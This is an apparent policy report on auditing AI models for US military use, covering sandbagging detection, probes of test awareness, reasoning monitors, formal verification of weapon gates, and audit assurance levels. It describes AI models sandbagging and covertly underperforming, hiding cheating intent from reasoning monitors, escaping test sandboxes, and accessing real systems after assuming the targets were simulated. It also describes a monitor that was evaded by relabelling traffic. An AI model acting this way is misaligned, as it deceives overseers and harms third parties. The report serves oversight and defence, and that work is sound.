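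In phase one, the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly accused all three honest ones. An auditor who accused every model would have been right about two, as many as the blue team got right with retraining. An agency that acted on the false accusations would have discarded three sound models.

The most useful finding was that retraining on a single correct worked example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it did not reliably show which models had been sandbagging. But an auditor checking a limit on capability doesn't need to know that, because a retrained model that can help make a nerve agent exceeds the limit whether it was hiding the ability or had just never shown it. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with passwords may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag on their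 own, and that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a success rate reliably.

Sandbagging has since appeared outside such games. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on safety research tasks.

Recent work has replaced the human teams with AI auditors. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes an auditing agent that had 15 turns to identify a bias planted in a medical model. It could question the model or spend two turns on a tool for reading the model's internals. It identified racial bias most often, then gender bias, and age bias least often. Without the internal tools, the agent did better on models that put their bias into words more often (a correlation of 0.79). Earlier work cited in the paper found that a tool could produce informative readings without improving the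 auditor's conclusions.

Failing to find hidden behaviour is weak evidence that a model has none, unless the auditors can show how often their method finds behaviour of that kind. The Department could measure this by secretly including a few models with known faults in each audit. If the auditors find only two in ten of those faults, a clean report on the real model should add little confidence that it has no hidden faults.

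### Inspecting the model's internals

Internal inspection does not depend on what the model chooses to write. A language model passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple formula that looks for a pattern in those numbers. To build one for test awareness, Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the differences between the two sets of activations to get a direction *v*, and scored any new prompt with activations *a* by

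*s* = *a* · *v*

A higher score means the activations look more like those for a real user. In all six open models tested, with 7 to 49 billion weights, the score from the best layer separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7. But a grading model found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9 percent of the models' written answers, and the probe's score hardly predicted which answers would mention a test.

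Anyone searching these models' transcripts for remarks about being in a test would therefore conclude that the models seldom noticed. But the probe is far from conclusive. An AUROC of 0.7 means it puts three pairs in ten in the wrong order, and it may partly be detecting the difference in style between a chat and an exam question. Steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs, gave better evidence. Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side made the models write about tests more often, so the direction has at least some connection to awareness.

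Steering can also suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, which lets an auditor see how it behaves when it is unaware. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved in the test as it did with real users. Anthropic tried something similar on Mythos Preview. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the results, the model then cooperated more with human misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Its rates of misconduct stayed below those of two older, unsteered Claude models. Auditors should ask for results like these, which estimate how much of a model's good conduct depended on the test.

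These methods need the model's weights and usually a skilled team, and normally only the vendor has both. They can also give wrong results. In the sandbagging game, probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tasks, but the honest models' odd habits caused false alarms. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than Anthropic believes, even though the company has better access to Claude than any outsider.

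### Written reasoning as evidence

Most current models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. Auditors can read this reasoning and have found plenty of misconduct that way. The method works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's actions, and training can stop it from doing so.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, and had a second model read its reasoning for signs of cheating. They then penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate. Anyone who counted only the cheating that the model discussed openly would have seen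 an improvement. The researchers recommend that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

An auditor should ask the vendor whether any training reward or penalty depended on the model's written reasoning. If it did, the absence of misconduct in that reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model behaved well. An admission of misconduct is still worth following up, since the training would have discouraged such admissions.

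A model's written reasoning can mislead even without such a penalty. Mythos 5 wrote that it believed its targets were simulated, but this was a poor guide, because it often went ahead when it could also state that real people would come to harm. Models also need to write out less of their reasoning than they used to. 凤凰网 reports that UK AISI found GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, up from a previous best of about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute has no data on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

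Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving models are weakening, some faster than they had expected. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. For military use, this favours logging a model's reasoning but not basing any finding on it alone. Other systems' records of what an agent did are better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

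### Apollo Research's proposal for defence testing

Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025) applies these concerns to the Department and the intelligence agencies. Apollo tests models for scheming, which it describes as pursuing misaligned goals while hiding true capabilities or objectives. It wants the agencies to check whether a model tries to disable its oversight, copy out what it believes are its own weights, underperform on purpose, sabotage a task, or lie about what it has done. It also wants control evaluations, which test whether the safeguards around a model would contain the harm if the scheming tests missed something.

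The tests would fit into the Department's existing stages. Developers would run them first in controlled environments. Testers would then repeat them in realistic conditions, starting with unclassified information and low stakes and moving up gradually. A model that showed any worrying behaviour would return to the first stage. Before testing begins, agencies would write down the results they expect, for instance in the Department's existing test plan, and they would then compare the actual results with them. Apollo suggested that, until new official guidance arrived, the agreements under which the Department buys prototypes should include "acceptable failure rates" for these tests.

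Setting the rate in advance is a good idea because it stops an agency that badly wants a model from deciding afterwards that three sabotage attempts in 1,000 runs are tolerable. But Apollo proposes no figures, and a rate is only as informative as the tests behind it. A model that recognises the tests could stay within the agreed rate during testing but exceed it in use. To address this, an agreement could also limit how much the model's behaviour may differ between runs that look like tests and runs that don't.

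A model with a backdoor that has a 40-bit trigger will pass testing whatever failure rate the parties agree to accept. Apollo acknowledges the general problem that absence of evidence is not strict evidence of absence, and offers control evaluations as the answer. Testers can run these without knowing the trigger, by replacing the model with one they have instructed to misbehave and checking whether the surrounding safeguards stop it.

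## Limits enforced outside the model, and what can be proved about them

A safeguard outside the model can hold even if the model recognises tests or has a backdoor. It is ordinary software, and often short, so engineers can test it and sometimes also prove that it works.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Engineers write the specification in a formal language, and they also need a formal description of what the machine does with each instruction. The proof shows that the program always meets the specification when it runs on a machine that matches this description. A small program called a proof checker examines every step, so nobody has to trust the person or AI model that wrote the proof.

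Suppose a gate should accept a signature only if it is at most two minutes old. The programmer has the gate subtract the signing time from the current time and accept any result up to two minutes. A signature dated next Tuesday gives a negative result, so the gate accepts it. Testers could run 3,000 ordinary cases without trying a future date. An attempt to prove that the gate accepts only signatures from the last two minutes would fail on that case, because a proof has to cover every input.

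Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a machine-checked proof covers only its specification and its model of the system. If the specification contained the same mistake as the program, the proof would succeed and the fault would remain. Now that AI can do much of the proving, Tolmach and Klaus think the hard part is deciding what to prove and under which assumptions.

### Proofs about neural networks

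A neural network is also a program, so people can try to prove things about it directly. The classic case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which a prototype replaced with 45 small neural networks that fit in under 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers (the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds) and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) objected that this could not rule out bad advice for inputs between the tested points.

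The networks are hard to analyse because they contain units that output max(0, *x*), which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A toy network shows how a proof can handle these units. It takes a number *x* between −1 and 1, computes *h*₁ = max(0, *x*) and *h*₂ = max(0, −*x*), and outputs *y* = *h*₁ + *h*₂. The claim to prove is that *y* never exceeds 1. Each *h* can reach 1, so adding their separate maximums proves only that *y* is at most 2. The claim can be proved by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x* is positive or zero, *h*₂ is 0 and *y* = *x*. If *x* is negative, *h*₁ is 0 and *y* = −*x*, so *y* is at most 1 in both cases.

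An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, so in the worst case a proof would have to go through 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues' tool split a unit into cases only when it had to, and splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough. In about 11 hours of computing, it proved that 42 networks never advise "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead. It ran out of time on another property. It also found an input where one network's advice disagreed with the original table, a fault the developers planned to fix by retraining. A further property failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the networks' behaviour turned out to be acceptable and the property too strict.

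Tools have improved since then. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe the problems that tool developers, universities and companies proposed for a yearly competition between such tools. These are some of the problems from 2025:

| Network | Weights | What the tools try to prove |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice is right throughout a stated range of encounters |
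| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changing every pixel by up to 1/255 of its range never changes the label |
| Aircraft-part wear estimator | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in an expected range for given sensor readings |
| Power-grid predictor | 4,000 to 680,000 | The predicted settings never exceed the grid's physical limits by more than a tolerance |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changing chosen pixels, from one to all 150,528, never changes the label |

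A tool can run out of time on any of these problems, so their sizes don't show what a tool is guaranteed to solve. The tools can also give wrong answers, so an auditor would be wise to run a second tool. The competition deducts 150 points for an incorrect answer and gives 10 for a correct one.

Transformers are so hard to verify that the competing team that proposed the vision transformers made them relatively shallow and narrow. Language models are transformers too, and the 400-billion-weight Llama 4 model mentioned earlier is about five million times larger than those. FlashProve can prove how Llama 4 produced one answer, but a limit on behaviour has to hold for every input.

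### Limits that nobody can write as a formula

Even a tool that could handle a model of that size would need a formula to prove. The formula has to refer to things the program handles, such as pixel values or advice scores, and "every target is lawful" does not translate into those terms. Under the law of war, lawfulness depends partly on whether an object contributes effectively to military action and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Those judgments depend on facts that may not be in any file, and two careful lawyers can weigh the same facts differently. Someone could write a substitute, such as a maximum ratio of estimated civilian deaths to a target's assigned value. A proof would then show that the system stayed within that ratio, which might have little to do with the law.

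"The model never deceives" has a different problem. The intelligence assistant's answer "no record of that unit" is honest if its search found nothing, and deceptive if the search found the unit and the model concealed it. Comparing the answer with the search log could catch a simple case like this. But a general formula would have to identify what the model takes to be true from the numbers inside it. Nobody knows how to write such a formula, and probes give only a rough indication of what the model takes to be true.

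Some narrower rules are easy to state exactly, such as "No strike command names coordinates within 500 metres of an entry on the no-strike list." This rule would prevent some unlawful strikes, but it wouldn't protect a school that is missing from the list. Because the rule doesn't mention the model, ordinary software can enforce it without anyone understanding the weights.

### Restricting what the model can reach and do

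Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its task requires. The intelligence assistant needs to read the unit files but not to edit them or send email. A backdoor could still make it give a false answer, but could not make it alter the file that would expose the error.

Network isolation limits which machines the model can contact. A model on a classified network may still be able to reach many other military computers, so it needs its own boundary. A sensible default is to block all outgoing traffic and list the exceptions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company's computing clusters now block outgoing traffic by default.

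A gate then checks each action that the permissions and the network still allow. It can refuse a strike command or an email, but refusal is not enough for a machine already moving. For such machines, engineers use run-time assurance, in which a monitor tracks how close the machine is to a limit and a simple trusted controller takes over before the machine reaches it.

Suppose a model steers a small drone that must not cross a border. The trusted controller can only brake and hover. If the drone approaches at speed *v*, braking starts after a delay *τ*, and the drone slows at a rate *a*, the controller has to take over at a distance of at least

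*d* = *vτ* + *v*² / (2*a*)

A drone flying at 20 metres a second, with a half-second delay and braking of 5 metres per second squared, needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. A proof that it never crosses the border needs to cover the monitor, the controller and the physics of braking. The proof can leave out the model, because the controller takes over regardless of what the model outputs. But if a tailwind cuts the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 60 metres, so a takeover 50 metres from the border leaves it 10 metres over. An auditor should therefore ask for the takeover distance in the worst wind the operator is allowed to fly in.

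This arrangement also needs a safe action to fall back on. A drone can hover, but if a missile-defence system holds its fire, an incoming missile may hit the ship.

### The weapon rule as a gate

The rule written out earlier, that no weapon command runs without a fresh human authorization tied to it, suits a gate well. The gate sits between the model and the weapon-control software, which accepts commands from nowhere else. To approve a command, the officer's device signs a message containing the command's hash, the time and a serial number. The property to prove is that whenever the gate releases a command *c* at time *t*,

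there is an authorization *a* with: valid signature(*a*), hash in *a* = *H*(*c*), 0 ≤ *t* − *s* ≤ *T*, and *a* not used before

Here *s* is the signing time and *T* is the longest delay allowed. The property must hold for every sequence of inputs, including any text the model could output, so the proof doesn't depend on whether the model is honest, mistaken or backdoored.

A proof also covers failures at moments that testers tend to miss. Suppose the gate releases a command and then records the authorization as used. If the power fails between the two steps, the gate restarts with no record, and the same authorization can release the command again. The gate should record the authorization as used before releasing the command. A power failure between the steps then loses the command, and the officer has to sign again, which is inconvenient but much safer.

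A gate that refused every command would satisfy this property, so the specification needs a second one, for example that the gate releases every properly authorized command within one second. Officers would notice the lack of the second property sooner than the lack of the first, probably when they urgently needed a command to go through.

The proof assumes that nobody can forge a signature, that the gate's clock is right, and that the hardware behaves as described. Attestation can help show that the gate in the field is the one the proof covers. Someone also has to inspect the wiring and the weapon's software for a second route to the weapon, such as a maintenance port, because the gate can't block commands that bypass it.

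Several serious failures could occur without violating the property. An officer may authorize a strike on a building that the file labels as a barracks but is actually a school. The command matches the authorization, so the gate releases it. The signing device should display the location given in the command itself, because an approval screen drawn by software under the model's control could show one target while requesting a signature for another. This would remove part of the risk, but the label "barracks" would still come from the files and could be wrong.

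A thief with an officer's key could also defeat the gate. Requiring two officers' keys would make theft harder but would slow the process. And the model can do harm through actions it is permitted to take. It can rank targets badly, leave out evidence of civilians, or send an officer so many requests, such as 500 in an hour, that the officer stops reading them. The gate could cap the number of requests, but this would not ensure that the officer reads the ones that get through.

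### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, most software was too expensive to prove correct. The standard example of that expense is seL4, the core of an operating system, which controls what memory and devices other programs can use. Its proof, announced in 2009, took about 20 person-years and ran to about 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026).

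AI has quickly made it feasible to formally verify much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any break it. For 239 of these tests, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes could cause a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers write into the code). It also patched some bugs. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the output at a billion lines of proof code.

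The comparison with seL4 overstates what the newer work proved. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, while the proofs for the 123 libraries show only that certain programs built from them don't fail in certain ways. A weapon gate could meet that standard and still accept an expired signature, unless a programmer had written the expiry rule into the code as an assertion. The library proofs also assume a program that does one thing at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a modelled version of Linux and a RISC-V processor. They don't rule out other bugs in the same libraries.

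A Google project comes closer to what a gate needs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove security properties of the software behind the messaging app Signal. One was authentication, meaning that a message comes from the person it appears to come from. The proofs apply to the machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not the whole library.

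The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The proof checker verifies the proof, but an auditor has to read those 26,000 lines, or trust someone who has, because a mistake in them could make the theorem useless without invalidating the proof. Keles is optimistic about formal verification but finds that people mean very different things by "formally verified" software, so an auditor should ask which property was proved, about which compiled program, and under which assumptions.

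A weapon gate could be a small program that handles one command at a time, with a specification short enough for officers and lawyers to discuss. The Department could now reasonably ask a supplier to prove that the program, including its signature-checking code, meets that specification, and should expect to spend more effort on the specification than on the proof.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs from software to its effects on the world. The approach uses a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and the specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof or other checkable certificate that the system's effects will stay within the specification if the world model is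 right. For the drone, the world model would describe wind and braking, and the specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the border on any flight.

The main objection is that such a guarantee is only as good as the world model. This problem already arises with ACAS Xu. Katz and colleagues proved facts about the networks' advice, but they did not prove that aircraft following it would avoid each other, which also depends on how both aircraft move. That physics is fairly well understood, but a world model for targeting would have to describe where civilians go, how an enemy misleads sensors, and how officers respond to many alerts at once. If the model left out a family sheltering in a warehouse, a valid proof would not rule out a strike that killed them.

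Supporters reply that the world model can allow for a range of possibilities, such as any wind up to 15 metres a second, rather than predict exactly what will happen. The proof then has to hold for the whole range. If instruments detect a stronger wind, the trusted controller can land the drone. Supporters add that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down lets other people criticise them. This is a good reply for drones and power grids, where sensors can detect that an assumption has failed. It is much weaker for targeting, because no instrument reliably detects when a file misidentifies the people in a building.

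In Defense One's *The AI arms race will be won on mathematical proof* (2025), two former White House officials argue that a proof guarantees intended behaviour in all conditions, "even the ones not yet imagined". Their main example is a quadcopter that expert hackers failed to break into after DARPA, the Department's research agency, had protected its flight software with mathematical proofs. That is an impressive result for conventional flight software. But a proof covers only the conditions its assumptions allow, and those assumptions may well exclude a condition nobody has imagined.

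### A boundary that nobody had checked

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some of its models had had internet access during tests that everyone involved believed were offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the tests, which asked Claude models to break into fictional computer systems and told them they were in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration error in environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company, had left the internet connection open, and models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to three organisations. In the UK AISI incident described earlier, by contrast, the testers had allowed internet access on purpose.

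Neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by publication had not noticed anything either. In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, from January, in a set of runs that the July review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

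Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By September it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Both conclusions matter to an auditor, but the isolation would have been far easier to check, because someone could have tried to open an outside web page from the test machine before the first run.

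Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. It now asks outside testers to confirm the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. It also asks them to word limits in prompts as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements about the environment, because those statements may be wrong. A new monitor on Anthropic's own systems blocks suspicious actions before they run, ends the task and alerts a person.

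Anthropic also checked whether its monitors would have caught the incidents. The new blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A different monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A gate that checks only a network address or a signature can't fail this way because it doesn't use the model's explanation.

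That same July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment that really was isolated, by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. A proof that the isolation software was correct might have prevented that escape, if it had covered the faulty code. It would not have helped Anthropic, because the connection would have been open even if the software had been flawless. On a classified network, an auditor should therefore try the forbidden connections from the model's own account, and try them again whenever the configuration changes.

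## Who audits, with what access, and how much confidence results

An auditor who chose which records to examine can deserve more trust than one who saw only what the operator handed over, even if both ran the same tests on the same system.

### Four possible auditors

No auditor is independent of every claim. A vendor can audit the Department's promises, and the Department's testers can audit the vendor's claims, but neither can audit its own side.

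| Auditor | Independence | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own team | None from the vendor's claims; some from the operator's, although the operator is a customer | Knows the model best | Weights and training records, but often nothing from the classified network |
| Buyer's test staff | Separate from the vendor, but in the same organization as the people who want the system | Know the mission and the adversary; may lack AI specialists | Users, logs and classified data, but seldom the training records |
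| Another government body, such as GAO | Outside both the vendor and the Department | Experienced investigators, with varying knowledge of AI | Can demand official documents, but may need the vendor's consent to study the model |
| Cleared private auditor | Outside both, but needs the government for clearances and probably for fees | Can hire specialists | Only what its contracts grant |

Brundage and colleagues don't count a company's internal audit team as independent, even if it works separately from the product teams. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, and limit how much of an audit firm's income comes from one client. Other industries typically set that limit at 10 or 15 percent, which may be too strict for a field with so few clients.

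A cleared private firm could easily exceed any such limit, because its largest client would probably be the government, which also runs the system under audit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists remedies including pooled funding, a regulator that rotates auditors from an approved list, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Congress could, for example, pay for the audit and have someone outside the Department assign the auditor.

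According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), AI developers currently decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats.

### Five steps of access

An auditor who can only send prompts and read the answers can measure how often the intelligence assistant invents a military unit, but such access is a poor way to find behaviour that someone has hidden.

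The next step is access to the model's internals. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much this access helps in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied each network's size, number of queries, and access to the model's internals. More queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to internals when the task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. But access to internals was decisive for catching a developer who had passed off the model's answer to one question as its answer to another.

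They also tried to detect lies told by four large language models. Access to one internal layer made a crucial difference. Access to more layers mattered less, and didn't always help with unfamiliar kinds of lie. The manipulation test used small classifiers, so its result may not carry over to large language models. Still, it suggests that auditors should ask for more test runs if they trust the vendor, and for access to the model's internals if they suspect the vendor.

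Training records can reveal behaviour that the finished model no longer shows. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) warn that signs of scheming can grow during training and then become hidden as the model learns to word its reasoning innocently. They cite measurements from the training of OpenAI's o3, during which the share of runs where the model remarked on being tested rose from 2 percent to over 20 percent. An auditor can see such a change only with access to versions of the model saved during training or to the vendor's measurements of them.

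Interviews with staff reveal shortcuts and worries that nobody wrote down, but staff may hold back, especially if a manager is in the room.

Operating logs record what the system did for real users. The auditor should choose the entries at random. If one search in 100 broke a rule, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one breach, but a sample chosen by the operator might include none.

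The auditor also has to find out what the logs and monitors miss. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent one person to Anthropic for three weeks to attack the monitoring of the company's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues report that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic, so the monitor no longer covered it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

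On a classified network, neither the vendor nor the operator alone can grant all five kinds of access. An auditor therefore needs agreements with both, and either can weaken the audit by refusing.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level includes the access required by the levels below it. The costs are their own rough estimates.

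| Level | Time and cost | Scope and access | What it can detect | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | One system; queries to several versions, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Most of what the company states |
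| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems and wider company practice; some internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff don't follow | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving anyone |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The whole company; all weights and training data, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
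| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | The whole company and its hardware; tamper-evident logs, several independent teams, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs and secret copies without safeguards | Nobody has a wholly new way to cheat, and well-studied cryptography is sound |

An audit's assurance level (AAL) indicates how much confidence its findings warrant, not how safe the system is. For example, an AAL-4 audit could establish beyond reasonable doubt that a company's safeguards are very poor.

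AAL-4 is meant to work even against a well-funded and determined cheater. Auditors would use hardware attestation, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and pay whistleblowers who report hidden computing. A government would probably have to take part, and some auditors might need security clearances.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One reason is that it is hard to prove that no employee has carried a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick or switched off a safety filter. Auditors would also have to keep watching, because a later change can invalidate a finding. The evidence they need is often information the company has to keep secret.

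A rough estimate was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon. That now looks optimistic for AAL-3. METR had deeper access at Anthropic than AAL-1 calls for, but its visit involved one person for three weeks, while AAL-3 takes several teams and several years. Anthropic has since promised outside reviewers ongoing access, which would be a better start toward AAL-3.

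### Grading an imagined audit

Suppose a cleared private firm spends four months auditing build 12 of the intelligence assistant. In a test facility, the firm asks the assistant 3,000 unrelated questions about units missing from the files, and it fabricates nothing in its answers. The vendor shows the firm the model's internals and samples of its training records, and the firm interviews staff at the vendor and the agency. The firm meets every condition for AAL-2 except access to material from the live network. The agency won't release any because the logs would reveal which foreign units its analysts are watching.

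This audit reaches only AAL-1 because AAL-2 requires auditors to verify that the system they examined is the one in use, and here they have only the agency's word. The live assistant might run a different build or have new standing instructions, and another 30,000 tests in the facility wouldn't reveal that.

Auditors could get the missing evidence without exposing the agency's secrets. Each live server could produce a daily signed attestation of the weights and standing instructions without revealing analysts' questions. The auditors would also need to read a random sample of log entries on the agency's premises. With both, the audit would reach AAL-2. To reach AAL-3, the firm would need years of access, authority to examine anything, and payment from a source other than the organizations it audits.

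This example extends the levels by applying the same requirements to the operator as to the vendor. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors count a refusal against a company unless it gives an adequate reason. The agency's reason here is adequate, but the level stays at AAL-1.

### Protecting secrets during the review

Other fields have long-established ways of showing secrets to outsiders, and Charnock and colleagues list several. Visitors to accredited US facilities for highly classified intelligence hand over their phones, and cleared staff escort anyone without a clearance. Inspectors from the European Central Bank work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In patent lawsuits, reviewers read source code on computers belonging to the owner's side and cannot take copies away. An agency could adopt all of these measures and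 have a security officer check the auditors' notes before the notes leave the building. It could also divide the material so that no auditor sees all of it, although someone would still have to combine the findings.

The auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret, because a vendor that sees them can train its model on them. Anthropic and UK AISI have tried PySyft, software that uses protected hardware to hide each side's material from the other, but so far only on small systems outside production.

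Control over the final report is harder to settle. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, though both companies have publicly endorsed editorial independence for evaluators (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, 2026). Another person said that the information readers need to judge the risk can include what a company considers a trade secret.

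In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then investigated at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the researchers' report.

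Charnock and colleagues would allow redactions only on narrow grounds, never because a finding is unfavourable, and would have the auditor state whether any redaction affects the conclusions. In a classified audit, the agency being audited may also decide what is secret. For example, the finding "the weapon gate fails when the data link drops" is itself a military secret. The public version might have to read "the gate did not meet its limit in one of the listed conditions", so the public would still learn that the gate failed.

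### Checking a public summary of a classified report

Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary with the auditor's signed statement that the summary is fair. A second cleared reader, perhaps on the staff of a congressional committee, could compare it with the full report. Publishing the audit's questions and pass marks before the work begins would also let anyone see whether the summary left any out.

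The auditor can publish a hash of the full report on the day of signing. If the government declassifies the report years later, anyone can then confirm that nobody has altered it. But if the agency first releases a version with only a few words blacked out, a foreign intelligence service could try likely words until the hash matched. The auditor can prevent this by adding a long random number to the report before hashing it and keeping the number secret until the government declassifies the full report.

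These steps make a misleading summary riskier for the person who signs it. They don't let the public check the evidence.

### The objection from safety engineering

An independent, thorough audit can still measure the wrong thing. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have adopted the terms of safety engineering but removed much of their meaning. Their main example is the safety case, traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The acceptable level of safety is decided separately, before the safety case is made. Khlaaf and Myers West object that Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses the safety case to set that level, which lets the company that builds the model decide how safe it has to be.

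They make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In computer security, red-teaming means staging a realistic attack to see whether an organization detects it and responds. In AI, it has come to mean prompting a model for harmful outputs and then patching the safeguards, often without considering any particular mission. The Department's Task Force Lima was supposed to create a framework for evaluating these models, and they fault it for testing general capabilities. Aviation regulators, by contrast, approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

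Khlaaf and Myers West cite safety integrity levels (SILs) as an example of a proper threshold. SILs limit how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. The last column below applies the earlier formula for clean tests.

| Level | Allowed chance of failure per demand | Clean trials needed to get below the upper figure, at 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 to 10 percent | about 30 |
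| SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1 percent | about 300 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 percent | about 3,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 percent | about 30,000 |

One reply is that these standards were developed for systems that engineers could specify in full. Engineers could list the parts of a reactor's shutdown system and work out how each might fail, but nobody can list the ways a language model, which accepts any text, might go wrong. Khlaaf and Myers West partly agree, writing that AI's unpredictability and general-purpose training multiply the possible failures. But they take this as evidence that the models are unfit for combat roles, not as a reason to relax the standards.

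The reply is right about some failures. The SIL figures hold only if real demands resemble the tested ones, and that assumption fails if a model recognises tests or an attacker picks the inputs. A conventional analysis of failing parts would probably not have predicted that Claude models would attack real companies after reasoning that their targets were simulated. In 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed worries about models acting on their own as speculative, but the incidents of 2026 have made that part of their argument outdated. Tests for such behaviour belong in a military audit even though older standards don't mention them.

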